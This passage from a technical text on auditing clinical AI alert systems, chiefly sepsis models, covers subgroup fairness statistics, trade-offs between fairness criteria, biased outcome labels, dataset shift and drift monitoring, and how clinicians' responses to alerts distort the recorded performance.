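The constants correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. To distinguish sensitivities of 60% and 50%, the auditor needs about 385 true cases in each group, and for 60% and 55% she needs about 1,530. If she can choose whom to sample, she should take about three times as many people from a group whose base rate is a tenth of the other's, because each person in that group contributes less information about sensitivity.

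Singh and colleagues also point out that the test can start from either of two assumptions. An outside auditor usually assumes that the gap is within tolerance and looks for evidence against this. A developer who wants to claim that a system is fair should instead assume that the gap is too large and collect enough data to reject that assumption. Otherwise, the developer could pass most easily by testing very few people, since a small sample is unlikely to provide enough evidence of an excessive gap.

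### Small groups and many comparisons

A system can work acceptably for women and for Black patients but badly for Black women, so auditors also check intersecting groups. These groups quickly become small. If age and race were unrelated at Tufts, there would be about four septic Black patients under 34, before dividing them by sex.

If a group is small enough, no result can be statistically significant. If a system catches 60% of true cases in every group, it would still miss every case in a group with only three true cases 6.4% of the time (0.4³), so even a complete failure there would not reach the usual 5% level. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates limits of this kind for the rate of unfavourable predictions. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) planted the same gap of 0.15 in groups of different sizes, and its method detected the gap in about 9% of runs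 with groups of five and 95% with groups of 120. The paper advises auditors to call a small group without a significant gap "unresolved" and, when they suspect harm, to examine the system's inputs and how staff use the system.

The usual remedy is to pool data across sites. The four health systems together had 198 sepsis cases among Asian patients, enough for a margin of error of 7 points. But each system had retrained the model and used its own threshold, so a pooled figure could hide one hospital where the alerts failed these patients. Another approach borrows information from the other groups. *Model-based metrics* (2021) fits a statistical model to the distribution of scores and uses it to estimate performance in each group. For small groups, these estimates were more accurate than those based on the group's own data alone. *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups* (2023) develops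 estimators for small groups when patients are already receiving treatment that changes their outcomes. Borrowing assumes that the small group resembles the others in some respects, and an auditor has to check that assumption using the small group's few cases.

Testing many groups produces false findings by chance. Three age bands, two sexes and four racial groups make 24 combinations, and with independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false finding is 71%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which raises the sample needed to detect a 10-point gap from 385 true cases per group to about 750. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict because it limits the expected share of findings that are false. *FairTree* (2026) uses Bonferroni in a method that searches the data for badly served groups, so the auditor doesn't have to name them all beforehand.

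Ranking groups by statistical significance is also misleading. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, simulated 16 diseases and 15 ways of grouping patients. The rank correlation between how often a grouping produced significant results and the size of its gap was 0.56. It rose to 0.78 when they divided each gap by the smallest gap the sample could detect. Large groups with modest gaps can therefore look worse than small groups with serious ones.

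Pass-or-fail verdicts can also be unreliable when the gap is near the limit. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) recalculated fairness audits under different numerical settings, with a limit of 0.05 on the gap. Verdicts changed in six of the 17 cases where the confidence interval contained the limit, and in none of the 43 where it did not. Auditors should report the interval as well as the verdict.

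### Multicalibration

Calibration can also fail in intersecting groups while holding in each larger one. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires scores to match observed rates within every group on a chosen list, and the groups may overlap. For a tolerance α, each group g and each score v must satisfy

|observed rate among members of g scored v − v| ≤ α

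The developer can achieve this by finding a group and score where the gap exceeds α, shifting those scores by the gap, and repeating until no such gap remains. The procedure must end because each shift lowers the Brier score, which cannot fall below zero, by the share of patients affected multiplied by the square of the gap. If each shift affects at least 1% of patients and corrects a gap of at least 5 percentage points, it lowers the Brier score by at least 0.000025. A system that starts with a Brier score of 0.029 therefore needs at most 1,160 shifts.

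That argument assumes the developer knows the true rates. With real data, adjusting the scores of a group with four septic patients mostly fits noise, so practical versions of multicalibration ignore groups below a minimum size. Multicalibration therefore protects small groups only as far as the data allow. It also doesn't equalise sensitivity or specificity across groups, and more data won't change that when base rates differ.

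### Equal PPV or equal error rates

Let p be a group's base rate, s its sensitivity and f its false-positive rate, which is 1 minus specificity. Among N people there are psN true alerts and (1 − p)fN false ones. The ratio of false to true alerts is (1 − PPV)/PPV, so

(1 − PPV) / PPV = (1 − p)f / (ps)

Solving for f gives the equation that Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used to explain a dispute over criminal risk scores:

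f = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × s

If two groups have different base rates but the same PPV and the same sensitivity, their false-positive rates must differ. The base rates of the oldest and youngest patients at Tufts, 7% and 0.7%, make the difference very large:

| Equal in both groups | Must differ | Base rate 7% | Base rate 0.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV 15%, sensitivity 60% | False-positive rate | 25.6% | 2.4% |
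| Sensitivity 60%, false-positive rate 10% | PPV | 31.1% | 4.1% |
| PPV 15%, false-positive rate 2.4% | Sensitivity | 5.6% | 60% |

A hospital can choose which row to aim for, but it cannot equalize PPV, sensitivity and false-positive rate all at once unless the system is perfect. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) notes that equal PPV and equal sensitivity are compatible, as in the top row, but that anyone asking for both should first look at the difference in false-positive rates.

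Chouldechova's example was COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended. With equal PPV and equal sensitivity, those base rates alone would make the false-positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. Sensitivity was also higher for Black defendants, which widened the gap.

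Choosing another threshold does not remove the conflict. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a version that uses the scores themselves. They ask for calibration within each group, the same average score for true cases in both groups, and the same average score for non-cases in both groups. Call these averages y and x. In a calibrated group, the average score equals the base rate, so

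p = py + (1 − p)x, which gives p/(1 − p) = x/(1 − y)

The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal. The only exception is x = 0 and y = 1, where the system gives every non-case a score of 0 and every true case a score of 1. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that the conditions cannot hold even approximately unless the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The result applies to estimates made by human judges as well as by software.

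### Which measure should give way

Kleinberg and colleagues take no side, but many others argue that the choice of fairness criterion depends on what happens to the people flagged. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), equal false-negative rates may matter most for a screening test that leads to a second look, equal false-positive rates for detention, and calibration for a score that a physician reads against one threshold. A sepsis alert is both a screening test and a clinical score, so this guidance supports both equal false-negative rates and calibration. Roy and colleagues choose equal rates of missed cases for sepsis, at a fixed overall rate of alerts, because delay can kill. At Tufts, this would mean a lower threshold for young patients and a higher one for old patients, whose base rate is ten times that of the young. Staff would stop receiving alerts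 for some older patients and start receiving them for younger patients at lower risk.

In *Predictably unequal*, Paulus and Kent (2020) limit the argument for equal error rates to "polar" decisions, where nearly everyone would prefer the same outcome, such as release from jail or a place in a scarce treatment programme. Antibiotics are different, since a patient without an infection does not want them. When a decision balances benefit and harm for each patient, an accurate estimate of her own risk serves her better than equal error rates across groups. The distinction is useful, but a sepsis alert is partly polar because it also takes up a nurse's time, which is scarce even when antibiotics are not.

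Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, object that developers often equalise error rates by making the system worse for the better-served group, and they prefer to compare net benefit. On the Tufts figures, at a threshold probability of 10%, the alerts achieve 22% of the maximum possible net benefit for patients under 34 and 20% for those over 69. The two groups do about equally well by this measure, although sensitivity is 35% for the younger group and 67% for the older group.

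Ordinary net benefit has a gap of its own. It is zero for every group when nobody receives treatment, although a group with more disease then suffers more. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues therefore add the existing burden:

Subgroup net benefit = (1 − base rate) + λ × net benefit

λ is the share of the harm that treatment prevents. The example uses a diabetes model and data on 477,558 people in UK Biobank, a large British research database. With no prevention programme, the value per 10,000 people was 9,801 for White people and 9,380 for Asian people. A model that included ethnicity raised these to 9,808 and 9,435, so the worse-off group gained more. Without ethnicity, the model underestimated Asian people's risk and gave them 32 fewer units of benefit. Enrolling a random 5% of everyone also narrowed the gap, but only by harming both groups.

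Removing race had a different effect on UTICalc, a calculator that helps doctors decide whether to take a urine sample by catheter from a feverish young child. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) compared the original version with a later one that dropped race and added two clinical facts. Sensitivity became more equal between Black children and others. The expected value of the children's outcomes, calculated from costs, hardly changed overall, and the change in the gap between the groups was not statistically significant. Anderson and colleagues conclude that equal predictions need not produce equal outcomes. That is true in general, but the outcome gap fell by more than half, from 0.0151 to 0.0068, and the comparison of recommendations, which covered only about 290 children, may have been too small to detect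 an improvement.

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, question whether unequal performance is evidence of unfairness. Even the best possible model will usually perform differently in groups whose members differ in age or health. They recommend reweighting the groups to match on such factors before comparing them. For Tufts, that would mean comparing false-alert rates for Black and White patients of the same ages. If the gap disappeared, the difference in age mix would explain it, although the White patients would still have received more false alerts.

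Calibration within groups should arguably take priority when staff must act on alerts quickly. If the same score means different risks in different groups, a nurse has a reason to treat their alerts differently, but she cannot make that adjustment for each patient in a few seconds. If sensitivity differs greatly between groups, the auditor should then ask what information is missing about the group with lower sensitivity, and whether a missed case does more harm in one group than another. If it does, the threshold formula gives different thresholds for those groups.

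### When the recorded outcome is biased

All these comparisons assume that the recorded outcomes are correct. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) found that this assumption was seriously wrong for software that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. The software predicted future health costs as a stand-in for medical need. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, so the software gave Black patients lower scores. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. As Roy and colleagues note, the overall performance figures did not reveal the problem.

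Sepsis audits have a similar weakness when, as in Wong and colleagues' study, the labels leave out patients whose sepsis staff did not recognise. Suppose two groups each have 100 septic patients, and staff recognise 90 in one group and 60 in the other. The model flags 60% of the recognised cases in both groups but only 10% of the unrecognised ones, whose signs are fainter. The audit would report a sensitivity of 60% for both groups, when the true figures would be 55% for the first and 40% for the second.

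In all four health systems, the recorded rate of sepsis among Black patients was 45% to 61% of the rate among White patients. Black patients may have been younger or had fewer of the conditions that lead to sepsis. Staff may also have missed more of their sepsis. An auditor cannot separate these explanations using the stored labels, and Pfohl and colleagues stress that such errors cannot be detected from the observed data without knowing how the bias arose. Having physicians review a random sample of untreated patients' charts in each group would help, though they can only review what staff recorded.

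Measurements can be biased too. Roy and colleagues cite a study by Sjoding and colleagues in which pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, missed dangerously low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in White patients. A model that uses those readings can reproduce the error in its outputs.

### Subtypes that nobody labelled

A system may also fail on a form of the disease that demographic tables don't list. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues (2020) called this hidden stratification. In one of their examples, a model detected pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. Many of the X-rays came from patients whose doctors had already inserted a chest drain. The AUROC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one, although the patients without a drain were the ones who still needed a diagnosis. The dataset labeled pneumothorax but not drains,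 so the researchers had to add the drain labels themselves.

Sepsis that begins in hospital may be a subtype of this kind. Wong and colleagues think that version 2 is probably better at detecting sepsis that patients already have on arrival. The AUROC was higher at Emory and MetroHealth, where 72% and 60% of cases began in the emergency department, than in Michigan and Oregon, where 39% and 44% did. This is weak evidence, because the four health systems differ in many other ways. The study did not report accuracy separately by place of onset, but an auditor with the same records could easily calculate it. For subtypes without a recorded marker, the auditor would have to read a sample of the missed cases and look for what they have in common.

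### When the overseer changes the gap

A system that is equally accurate across subgroups can still lead to unequal decisions. Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, asked 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care physicians to diagnose skin diseases from photographs. Without help, both groups were about 4 percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. The physicians then saw a suggestion from a system whose accuracy was 47% overall and very similar across skin tones.

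On the eight main diseases, the suggestions raised the accuracy of primary care physicians' leading diagnosis from 13% to 22%, and dermatologists' from 27% to 36%. But primary care physicians gained less on dark skin, which widened the gap in their accuracy between light and dark skin by 5 points. The researchers found no significant widening among dermatologists. They suggest that primary care physicians know less about what they can rule out on dark skin, and so are less able to judge whether a suggestion is plausible. If so, d′ would be lower for patients with dark skin, although the advice was equally good for both groups.

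The physicians worked from single photographs and learned the correct answer after each one, which seldom happens in a clinic. Still, the experiment shows that a fair system can lead to unfair decisions. Withdrawing the system would narrow the gap, but it would also lead to more wrong diagnoses, because primary care physicians became more accurate overall when they used it.

Evidence from the courts is mixed. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of judges' use of algorithms, reports that Stevenson and Doleac found that race predicted departures from the recommended sentence, with Black offenders receiving longer sentences. In another study in the review, judges followed a pretrial risk score 70% of the time, and the results held across race and gender. The review also cites a systematic review of 21 articles that found little evidence of unequal effects by race but noted that good studies were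 scarce. Judges usually have far more time than a nurse, so these findings don't show how someone with ten seconds would behave.

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found that women were more underrepresented among candidates an algorithm recommended than among candidates recruiters found through their own searches. Fairness improved slowly as recruiters worked with the recommendations. The researchers suggest a learning effect, but without a comparison group, changes in the jobs or applicants are hard to rule out.

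Warning the overseer about bias may help. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026), 48 people without legal training decided on parole for profiles in which criminal history was unrelated to race or sex. They decided without AI, with AI recommendations balanced across groups, and with balanced recommendations plus a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. Recommendations with charts reduced both sex and ethnic bias compared with unaided decisions, but were only marginally better than balanced recommendations alone. The bias figures were random, so the experiment tested how people react to a warning, not whether they can correct a real bias.

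Few deployed systems have had even a basic subgroup check. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* reviewed 23 studies and found that 18 discussed equity in some form but that formal evaluation of fairness was limited. Measuring how much staff rely on a system for each patient group would require even more data than measuring the system itself. In the Tufts data, patients under 34 set off 19 correct alerts. If nurses had seen these alerts and acted on about 60% of them, the margin of error on that rate would have been 22 percentage points either way, and reducing it to 5 points would take about four years of alerts.

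## Dataset shift and outcomes changed by the overseer

An auditor can pool four years of alerts only if the patients, the hospital's practices and the software stay much the same throughout, which they seldom do. Acting on alerts also changes the recorded outcomes, because staff treat the flagged patients and some of them then never develop the predicted condition.

### Three kinds of shift

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, sort dataset shift into three kinds, according to what changes and what stays fixed:

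| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the inputs (covariate shift) | The mix of patients | The risk of a patient with given inputs | A hospital admits more people from nursing homes |
| In the base rate (label shift) | The share of true cases | What true cases and non-cases look like | Influenza becomes common in winter |
| In the relation between inputs and outcome (concept drift) | The risk of a patient with given inputs | The mix of patients | Vaccination makes COVID-19 less deadly |

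*Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives vaccination as an example of dataset shift. A model that learned to predict COVID-19 deaths before there was a vaccine would dangerously overestimate the risk afterwards.

If the base rate in the 10,000-case example falls from 3% to 1% but true cases and non-cases look the same as before, sensitivity stays at 60% and specificity at 90%.

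| Base rate | True alerts | False alerts | All alerts | PPV | Net benefit at a 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 180 | 970 | 1,150 | 15.7% | 0.0072 |
| 1% | 60 | 990 | 1,050 | 5.7% | −0.0050 |

By the hospital's valuation, the alerts now do more harm than good. Their number has fallen by only 9%, so someone who just counts alerts would hardly notice. The AUROC has not changed, but calibration has. If the scores were accurate at a base rate of 3%, the odds behind every score are now about a third of what they were, and a stated risk of 10% corresponds to a true risk of 3.5%. To keep acting at a true risk of 10%, the hospital would have to raise the alert threshold to a score of about 25%.

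An input shift leaves each patient's risk unchanged, but calibration survives it only if the scores are right for every kind of patient. The two kinds of patient described earlier both scored 10%, although their true risks were 2% and 18%. If the low-risk kind grows from half of this group to four-fifths, the average risk among patients who score 10% falls to 5.2%.

Real events usually combine the three. According to *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma*, a widely used sepsis alert could not adapt to the change in patients during the COVID-19 pandemic, and its operators had to switch it off.

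### Testing on later periods and other sites

Before a system is deployed, an auditor can test it on data from after the training period. Duke University Hospital in North Carolina built a deep-learning model called Sepsis Watch using records from October 2014 to December 2015, and has used it since 2018. Its AUROC was 0.882 on held-out records from the same period and 0.943 on later records, so performance does not always fall on later data.

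Testing at another site usually changes more at once. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, ran Sepsis Watch on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio, from 2020 and 2021. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960, and they describe this as strong performance with little variation. Their preprint, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, also gives results at matched thresholds, which vary far more:

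| Emergency department | AUROC | Sensitivity when PPV is 20% | PPV when sensitivity is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akron City | 0.919 | 76% | 23.9% |
| Barberton | 0.906 | 71% | 23.1% |
| Green (no hospital attached) | 0.960 | 27% | 16.3% |
| Wadsworth (no hospital attached) | 0.928 | 61% | 20.1% |

Green, the department with the best AUROC, would catch the fewest cases at the same PPV, probably because its base rate was lower. Most of its visitors may have been easy to tell apart from septic patients, which raises the AUROC, while the scarcity of true cases kept the PPV down.

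The first version of Epic's model generalised much less well. In the audits above, its AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals in one network. In *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance*, Lyons, Hofford and colleagues (2023) studied more than 800,000 encounters from January 2020 to June 2022 to find out why. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker people. A pure base-rate shift would not change the AUROC, so the patients without sepsis must also have differed between hospitals, or sepsis itself must have looked different. Because there were only nine hospitals and the three traits probably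 occur together, nobody can tell which trait matters most.

The University of Michigan also quotes the researchers as saying that such models may be most useful at hospitals with less sick patients. The Green department gives reason for caution about this advice, because a better ranking there came with a worse PPV.

Sepsis Watch may be the more portable model, but the tests also differed. Summa's test covered only the first 36 hours of emergency visits, many of them presumably for minor complaints, and used a different definition of sepsis. A fair comparison would run both models on the same patients.

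A model can also transfer between two kinds of hospital in only one direction. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, studied a model that predicts death within two weeks, using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Models built at academic hospitals worked at community hospitals, but those built at community hospitals did not transfer to academic ones.

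### Changing the inputs on purpose

Auditors can also alter the inputs, so that they know exactly what changed. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) applied ten kinds of change to chest X-rays, including blur, rotation, lower contrast and a blocked-out centre, each at three strengths. They gave the altered images to two public classifiers and measured how much the Brier score worsened. They also checked whether monitoring software would have raised an alarm.

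Software that monitors for dataset shift compares a sample of new cases with a reference sample and doesn't need outcomes. Badea and colleagues tested two such monitors on an image classifier. The first compared a compressed version of the classifier's internal representation of the images and raised an alarm for 97% of the changes. The second compared the classifier's outputs and raised an alarm for 52%. They then altered the internal representation in six ways constructed so that the outputs could not change. Only the internal monitor raised an alarm, and it did so all six times.

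A hospital that investigated every alarm from the internal monitor would therefore spend time on harmless changes. The shift in average predicted probability best predicted a worse Brier score, whereas the internal measures did no better than guessing the average harm. But an internal measure best predicted a loss of AUROC, so monitoring outputs alone is not safe either. Both classifiers had failed the researchers' own minimum standard on these images, but a mediocre classifier is adequate for studying what alarms mean. Computer-generated blur is also only a rough substitute for a new scanner.

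### Monitoring without outcomes

In Toronto, Subasri and colleagues tested a monitor of this kind on real changes. They compared a classifier's outputs on reference patients and new patients in 14-day windows. The method detected differences in age and in where patients came from, as well as a change in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests, BNP (for heart failure) and D-dimer (for clots). With those changes, the AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12, although no patient's biology had altered.

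An upgrade of a third test, troponin, caused no detectable shift. Comparing the whole period with earlier years did not reveal a shift from the pandemic either, but the 14-day windows showed one in April 2020, during the first wave. Long windows average out short disturbances, while short windows contain fewer patients and so either miss small changes or produce more false alarms.

Comparing a model's inputs or outputs over time cannot detect a change that affects only the relation between inputs and outcome. For example, if vaccination halves the death rate among patients whose inputs are the same as before, the model's scores do not change either, so auditors can detect the change only from outcomes.

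### Control charts on calibration

A control chart tracks a running total and raises an alarm when the total leaves a set range. When the chart monitors calibration, the total is the difference between the number of outcomes that occurred and the number the scores predicted. Suppose the base rate is 3% and every patient's true risk falls by half while the scores stay the same. With an alarm limit of three standard deviations, the shortfall typically reaches the limit after about 1,200 patients, or about 29,000 if the risk falls by only a tenth. A monitor of two-week mortality is also always at least two weeks behind, because the outcomes aren't known until then.

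Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, tried a control chart on a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. They used the records of 2,434 patients in San Francisco and started monitoring in December 2019, with a 20% chance of a false alarm over the whole period. The chart raised an alarm in late 2020 and indicated that the shift had begun in May. By then, anaesthetists had changed how they gave anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic had changed who had surgery, and the virus had affected patients' health, but the chart could not distinguish between these causes.

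Half a year is slow, but a more sensitive chart would raise more false alarms. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, points out that testing calibration every day at the 5% level will almost certainly produce a false alarm within a year, and would produce about 18 on average if the tests were independent. His monitor limits the chance of any false alarm, however long it runs.

The calculation resembles a series of bets. For each case, Farran computes where the outcome fell within the model's predicted range and ranks that position among all earlier ones. If calibration is stable, every rank is equally likely, so a bet on any pattern in the ranks is fair. A gambler who starts with one unit and makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding 20 units. The alarm goes off at 20 units, so its lifetime false-alarm rate is at most 5%.

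On simulated data, this monitor detected shifts about as often as the best of seven standard methods, but took much longer when the shift affected only some kinds of case. A long stable history can also delay detection. Cases from after the shift gradually become part of the comparison, so a weak signal can fade before it sets off the alarm. Because the method detects only changes, it never flags a system that has been badly calibrated since its first day.

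| Method | What it detects | Time to an alarm | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing inputs or outputs | Input shifts, and base-rate shifts large enough to move the scores | Days to weeks | Many, if every harmless change counts as false |
| Control chart on calibration | Any shift that makes scores too high or too low | About six months in the surgery example | Set in advance for a fixed period (20% there) |
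| Monitor with a lifetime limit | Any change in calibration | Often longer, above all for shifts in part of the population | At most 5% ever |

Few hospitals routinely monitor their AI tools. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment, and *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* found only a few reports of monitoring in operation.

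### Recalibration

After an alarm, the simplest repair is to adjust the scores without changing the model. After the base-rate shift from 3% to 1%, subtracting 1.12 from the log-odds of every score restores calibration. A wrong calibration slope needs a second correction. Neither correction changes the order of the scores, so recalibration cannot help a model that no longer ranks patients well. Recalibration also requires recent outcomes. At a base rate of 1%, observing the 200 events suggested earlier for a precise calibration curve would take 20,000 patients, although correcting only the intercept requires fewer.

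The 2025 review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* describes a system that flags drift when the calibration error passes a limit and identifies recent, stable data for recalibration. *Validation is not enough* recommends rolling checks of the calibration slope or intercept, because calibration failed early after deployment. In that analysis, deterioration was more consistently associated with signs of changed workflow than with changes in the patient population.

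Retraining the whole model is more thorough but interferes with monitoring. When Feng and colleagues retrained the nausea model after every ten patients, its AUROC recovered from 0.59 to 0.63 and the chart showed no shift. In their simulations, retraining delayed the alarm for a large shift by a median of 80 patients, and with a small shift the alarm went off in fewer than half the runs. A delayed or missed alarm is fine if retraining has repaired the model, but the outcomes used for retraining may be misleading once staff act on the alerts.

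### When a useful alert counts as false

Feng and colleagues use TREWS, another sepsis system, as their example. It estimates the chance that a patient will go into septic shock if she receives only standard care. If the alert leads a clinician to give antibiotics early and the patient doesn't go into shock, nobody can observe whether she would have done so without them.

In the 10,000-case example, staff acted on 108 of the 180 true alerts. Suppose their treatment prevented the predicted outcome in two-thirds of those patients, or 72. The record then shows 72 more false alerts. Suppose also that staff diagnosed only 30 of the 120 cases that had no alert, because nobody tested the rest.

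| What the record reflects | True alerts | False alerts | Missed cases | PPV | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every outcome, as it would be without treatment | 180 | 970 | 120 | 15.7% | 60% |
| Treatment prevents 72 outcomes | 108 | 1,042 | 120 | 9.4% | 47% |
| Staff diagnose only 30 missed cases | 180 | 970 | 30 | 15.7% | 86% |
| Both | 108 | 1,042 | 30 | 9.4% | 78% |

An auditor who trusted the recorded PPV of 9.4% and applied a 10% threshold would advise the hospital to switch off alerts that had just protected 72 people. The recorded sensitivity is too high because the missing diagnoses raise it more than the prevented outcomes lower it. Statisticians call the error from missing diagnoses verification bias.

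The record also changes when staff respond differently to alerts. If they come to trust the alerts and act on 90% of the true ones, the recorded PPV falls to 6.3%. A control chart would then show drift even though the model had not changed. Recalibrating on these outcomes would lower the scores of the patients whom treatment had helped, and similar patients might then get no alert. The Sepsis Watch paper, *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, lists this feedback loop as an unsolved problem for retraining.

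Acting on a prediction can also make it come true. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) contrasts hospital readmission models, whose warnings lead to care that prevents readmission, with predictions of death that lead doctors to withdraw treatment. A milder form of this problem may affect sepsis audits, because an alert can prompt the culture and antibiotics that Wong and colleagues required before counting a patient as septic.

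### Silent periods and withheld alerts

The most direct way to observe outcomes that staff haven't changed is to hide the alerts for a time. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, note that a pause is simple in principle but can leave a hospital with a team that has nothing to do. It would also harm patients. Of the 203 alerts needed to estimate the PPV to within 5 points, about 32 would be true. At the rates assumed above, staff would have acted on 19 of these and prevented about 13 bad outcomes if they had seen the alerts.

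Withholding a random tenth of alerts, rather than all of them, leads to the same 13 preventable outcomes for the same precision. It takes ten times as long because it requires about 18,000 patients instead of 1,800, but the team can keep responding to the other alerts, and the estimate stays current while the withholding continues. It also shows whether the alerts help, because flagged patients with and without a visible alert are otherwise alike. A silent period before launch has an ethical advantage because it doesn't take alerts away from patients who were already getting them, but its results go out of date.

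*Actions Have Consequences* (2026) suggests a smaller experiment that establishes only whether predictions change outcomes at all. The operator sets aside a batch of cases for the experiment and repeats the experiment at intervals, since the result can change as staff gain or lose trust in the predictions.

In a randomised trial, researchers usually measure the model's performance only on the untreated group. Adding the treated group without correction can make the better of two models look worse, because when treatment prevents the outcome, a model that gives its highest scores to the patients who benefit most will seem to have ranked them badly. Chen and colleagues correct for this in two ways and average the results. One uses the untreated group to estimate each treated patient's risk without treatment, and the other estimates how much treatment lowered each patient's risk. In simulations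 and on real data, this method picked the better model more reliably than using the untreated group alone, but it still needs a randomised trial.

### Adjusting for treatment without a trial

If nobody will randomise, an auditor can look only at the patients staff left untreated. In the example, 9.6% of the alerts staff dismissed were true, below the real PPV of 15.7%, because staff were better than chance at choosing which alerts to dismiss.

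Feng and colleagues show that such data can still reveal drift if either of two conditions holds. The first is that treated and untreated patients have the same underlying risk when they share the same score and the same values of any other variables the auditor accounts for. The second allows treated patients to be at higher risk, as in this example, but requires the difference to stay constant over time. Under the second condition, the 9.6% is a biased estimate of the PPV, but a change in it is still evidence of drift.

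These conditions don't harm patients' health, but an auditor can't verify them from the same records. If clinicians sense that the model has deteriorated and then start to rely on other signs, the difference is no longer constant. In the simulated worst case, the power to detect the shift dropped by 30%. When staff relied on the model so heavily that they treated nearly everyone with a score above 50%, few high-risk patients remained untreated, and the chart took much longer to detect a shift concentrated among them. Weighting the untreated patients to resemble the treated ones doesn't solve this, because it requires some untreated patients at every score, and a rule such as "treat everyone above the threshold" leaves none above it.

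### Expert review of a sample

Expert review can recover some of the missing diagnoses. Suppose a physician reads the charts of 500 patients chosen at random from the 8,850 without an alert. She would find about seven true cases, which gives a 95% interval of 50 to 255 for the total number missed. With 180 true alerts, sensitivity could be anything from 41% to 78%. At ten minutes a chart, the review would take 83 hours. Reading more charts from patients just below the threshold, and weighting the results to account for the oversampling, would narrow the range.

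*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for deciding which outputs an expert should check before they take effect. The expert checks every output whose confidence is below a limit, plus a random share γ of the others. When a random check finds an error, the limit rises and more outputs go to review. When the expert finds an error in an output below the limit, the limit falls slightly. The aim is to let only a chosen share α of all errors escape review. Without confidence scores, keeping α at 10% would mean reviewing a random 90% of all outputs.

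The guarantee makes no assumptions about the data or the quality of the confidence scores:

|share of errors that escape − α| ≤ (1/η + 1/γ) / number of errors

Here η is the step size used to adjust the limit. With η = 0.1 and spot checks on 10% of the confident outputs, the numerator is 20. The system in the 10,000-case example makes 1,090 errors, so the share of errors that escape is within 2 percentage points of the target. If only the 120 missed cases count as errors, the margin grows to 17 points, so with a target of 10%, as many as 27% could escape. Gibbs and colleagues acknowledge this weakness when errors are rare, and offer a version that limits escaped errors as a share of all outputs.

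In tests on screening harmful chatbot responses, annotating interviews, and labelling texts and images, the method saved much of the reviewing effort. It assumes that the expert is always right. That assumption is weaker for a physician reading a chart after treatment, who may not be able to tell a prevented case from a false alert. Expert review therefore helps most with untreated patients.

Auditing also has to continue after launch. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) warns that a fixed set of reference cases cannot show whether an automated judge that checks clinical systems is still reliable on current patients. It recommends that clinicians also review new cases, some chosen at random and some high-risk, including outputs the judge accepted.

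### Why a hurried overseer notices late

The people who answer the alerts may not be the first to notice a problem, because each of them sees very few. At 1.65 alerts a month, a San Diego nurse would get a true alert about every four months at the old PPV of 15.7%, and about every eleven months at 5.7%. At the old PPV, the chance of a run of false alerts falls below 5% only when the run reaches 18, which would take her eleven months to see. The whole group gets 235 alerts a month, so the fall from about 37 true alerts to 13 would be obvious within a month to anyone who counted them.

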